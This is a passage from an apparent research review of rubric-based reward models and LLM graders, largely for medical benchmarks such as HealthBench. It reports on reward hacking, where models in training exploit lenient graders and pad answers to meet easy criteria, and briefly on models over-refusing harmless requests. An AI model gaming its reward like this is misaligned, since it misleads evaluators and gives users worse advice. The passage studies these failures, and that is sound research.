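Mu and colleagues also tried leaving out R_rm for safety-related requests, which makes the reward for those requests intermediary. The resulting model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Their automatic safety tests are intermediary too. They convert the probability of each named attribute into yes or no, then use only these answers to decide whether, for example, a refusal has the ideal style.

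Training an ordinary reward model on rule-based ratings would lose this property, because the trained model computes its score from the text of an answer rather than from the ratings. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a method in which a language model rates answers rule by rule to train a reward model. Mu and colleagues warn that such training can lose some of the rules. Their model trained on human ratings at first refused every harmless request in their tests, because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals of such requests.

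*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model with a concept bottleneck, which uses attributes such as helpfulness and correctness to predict which answer people prefer. To reduce annotation work, the method collects only the annotations predicted to be most informative. Correctness can be checked against facts, but helpfulness is so close to preference itself that it explains little about why people prefer an answer.

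Other researchers look for named attributes inside ordinary reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) finds a direction in a network's internal features for each of six attributes, including agreement and hedging, then shifts the features along that direction. One reward model's score rose steadily as the shift towards agreement grew, while another's responses to such shifts were only about 1% as large. These experiments show that a score can depend on an attribute, but the network still computes the score from all its features, so the attributes explain it only in general terms.

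### How often graders judge single criteria correctly

The accuracy of a score summed from rubric verdicts depends on the accuracy of those verdicts. OpenAI released 29,511 cases for checking HealthBench graders. Each case has a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and two to five physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases. The original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". By this measure, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

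Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The physicians' verdicts were "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that three newer graders matched the physicians' majority verdict on 70.4% to 79.6% of a sample of HealthBench criteria. For comparison, two physicians working on Hisada and colleagues' Japanese version agreed on 75.6%. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which uses criteria for financial reports, models agreed with experts 84.8% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. Small graders can be much less accurate. Mu and colleagues' largest model judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, while their smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

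Adding another grader catches fewer mistakes than expected because graders often make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, language-model graders gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Rerunning the same grader is no better as a check because it tests only consistency. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across repeated runs. Clarifying the rubric may not help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made graders agree more with each other but not with people.

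Shared leniency affects scores in a way that averaging can't remove. Suppose all criteria are positive and equally weighted, and a model really meets a share p of them. If the grader wrongly accepts a share a of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share b of the met ones, the average score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With p = 0.4, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.48, regardless of how many questions the test contains. In *MeditronFO* (2026), replacing GPT-4.1 with another grader raised one model's HealthBench score by 6.9 points, although the new grader also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

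The formula also suggests why rankings are more dependable than scores. If a and b are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the model with the higher p still gets the higher score. In *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), three graders ranked 16 models on conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the graders gave single scores, the two that differed most agreed on the rank of only 7 models. With sums of verdicts they agreed on 14, and after the researchers removed unsuitable criteria, on all 16. Removing those criteria partly built in the final agreement, since it dropped criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The improvement from 7 to 14 came before the removal, so it isn't affected.

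A correct verdict can still lower a good answer's grade if the criterion is wrong for the patient. For example, an answer that gives Japan's emergency number, 119, fails a criterion that requires another country's number. When Hisada and colleagues adapted translated criteria to Japanese medicine, 17.7% of the verdicts on the adapted criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when they graded again without changing the criteria.

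### Training that exploits the rubric

When a model trains on the grades, training favours the kinds of answer that the grader wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this by having three stronger models check the grader's verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met and measured the share that all three models rejected.

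| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Because the reward came from separate verdicts rather than a single score from 1 to 10, the researchers could trace each undeserved reward to a criterion. In 36% of these cases, the grader credited an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something merely similar to what the criterion required.

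A better grader doesn't help with faults that the rubric omits. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, strong graders using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's for 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same graders preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers covered more, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubrics were incomplete, with about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 9% on correctness or things to avoid.

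*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained on summed criteria replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the reply must not bury the advice to see a doctor.

When rubric scores are added up, an answer can make up for missing a crucial criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, each worth 0.5. The model meets the first, sending the patient to hospital, 10% of the time, and the second, reminding the patient to drink water, 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.30. Always including the reminder raises it to 0.55, and so does sending the patient to hospital 60% of the time. If an answer instead earns a reward of 1 only when it meets both criteria, and the two are independent,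 the average starts at 0.05. Always including the reminder then raises it only to 0.10, while sending the patient to hospital 60% of the time raises it to 0.30.

The researchers tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, keeping the criteria fixed and changing how the reward combined them. "Coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and training did not use.

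| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum over groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Single score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. The grouped reward did almost as well as the single score, and it is still intermediary because it follows from a verdict on each group. A readable rule can therefore avoid the worst effects of a sum. But even the single score recovered only 10.7 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost with the sum. The rest of the loss may come from what the criteria leave out, as Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest. A language model judged appropriateness, though graders from two model families preferred the untrained model's medical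 answers even without a rubric.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares the sum with the single score for another medical model. Which one did better depended on whether the test penalised long answers.

| Test | Sum of criteria | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
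| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Using the sum made the answers about twice as long, possibly because each additional criterion an answer meets raises the sum, while a grader that gives a single score may stop raising it once the answer is good enough. The developers chose the single score for training.

The rule for combining verdicts seems to matter less when no model is trained on the result. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting and grouping a fixed set of verdicts on finished answers and found none consistently better. During training, by contrast, a model can change its answers to exploit the rule.
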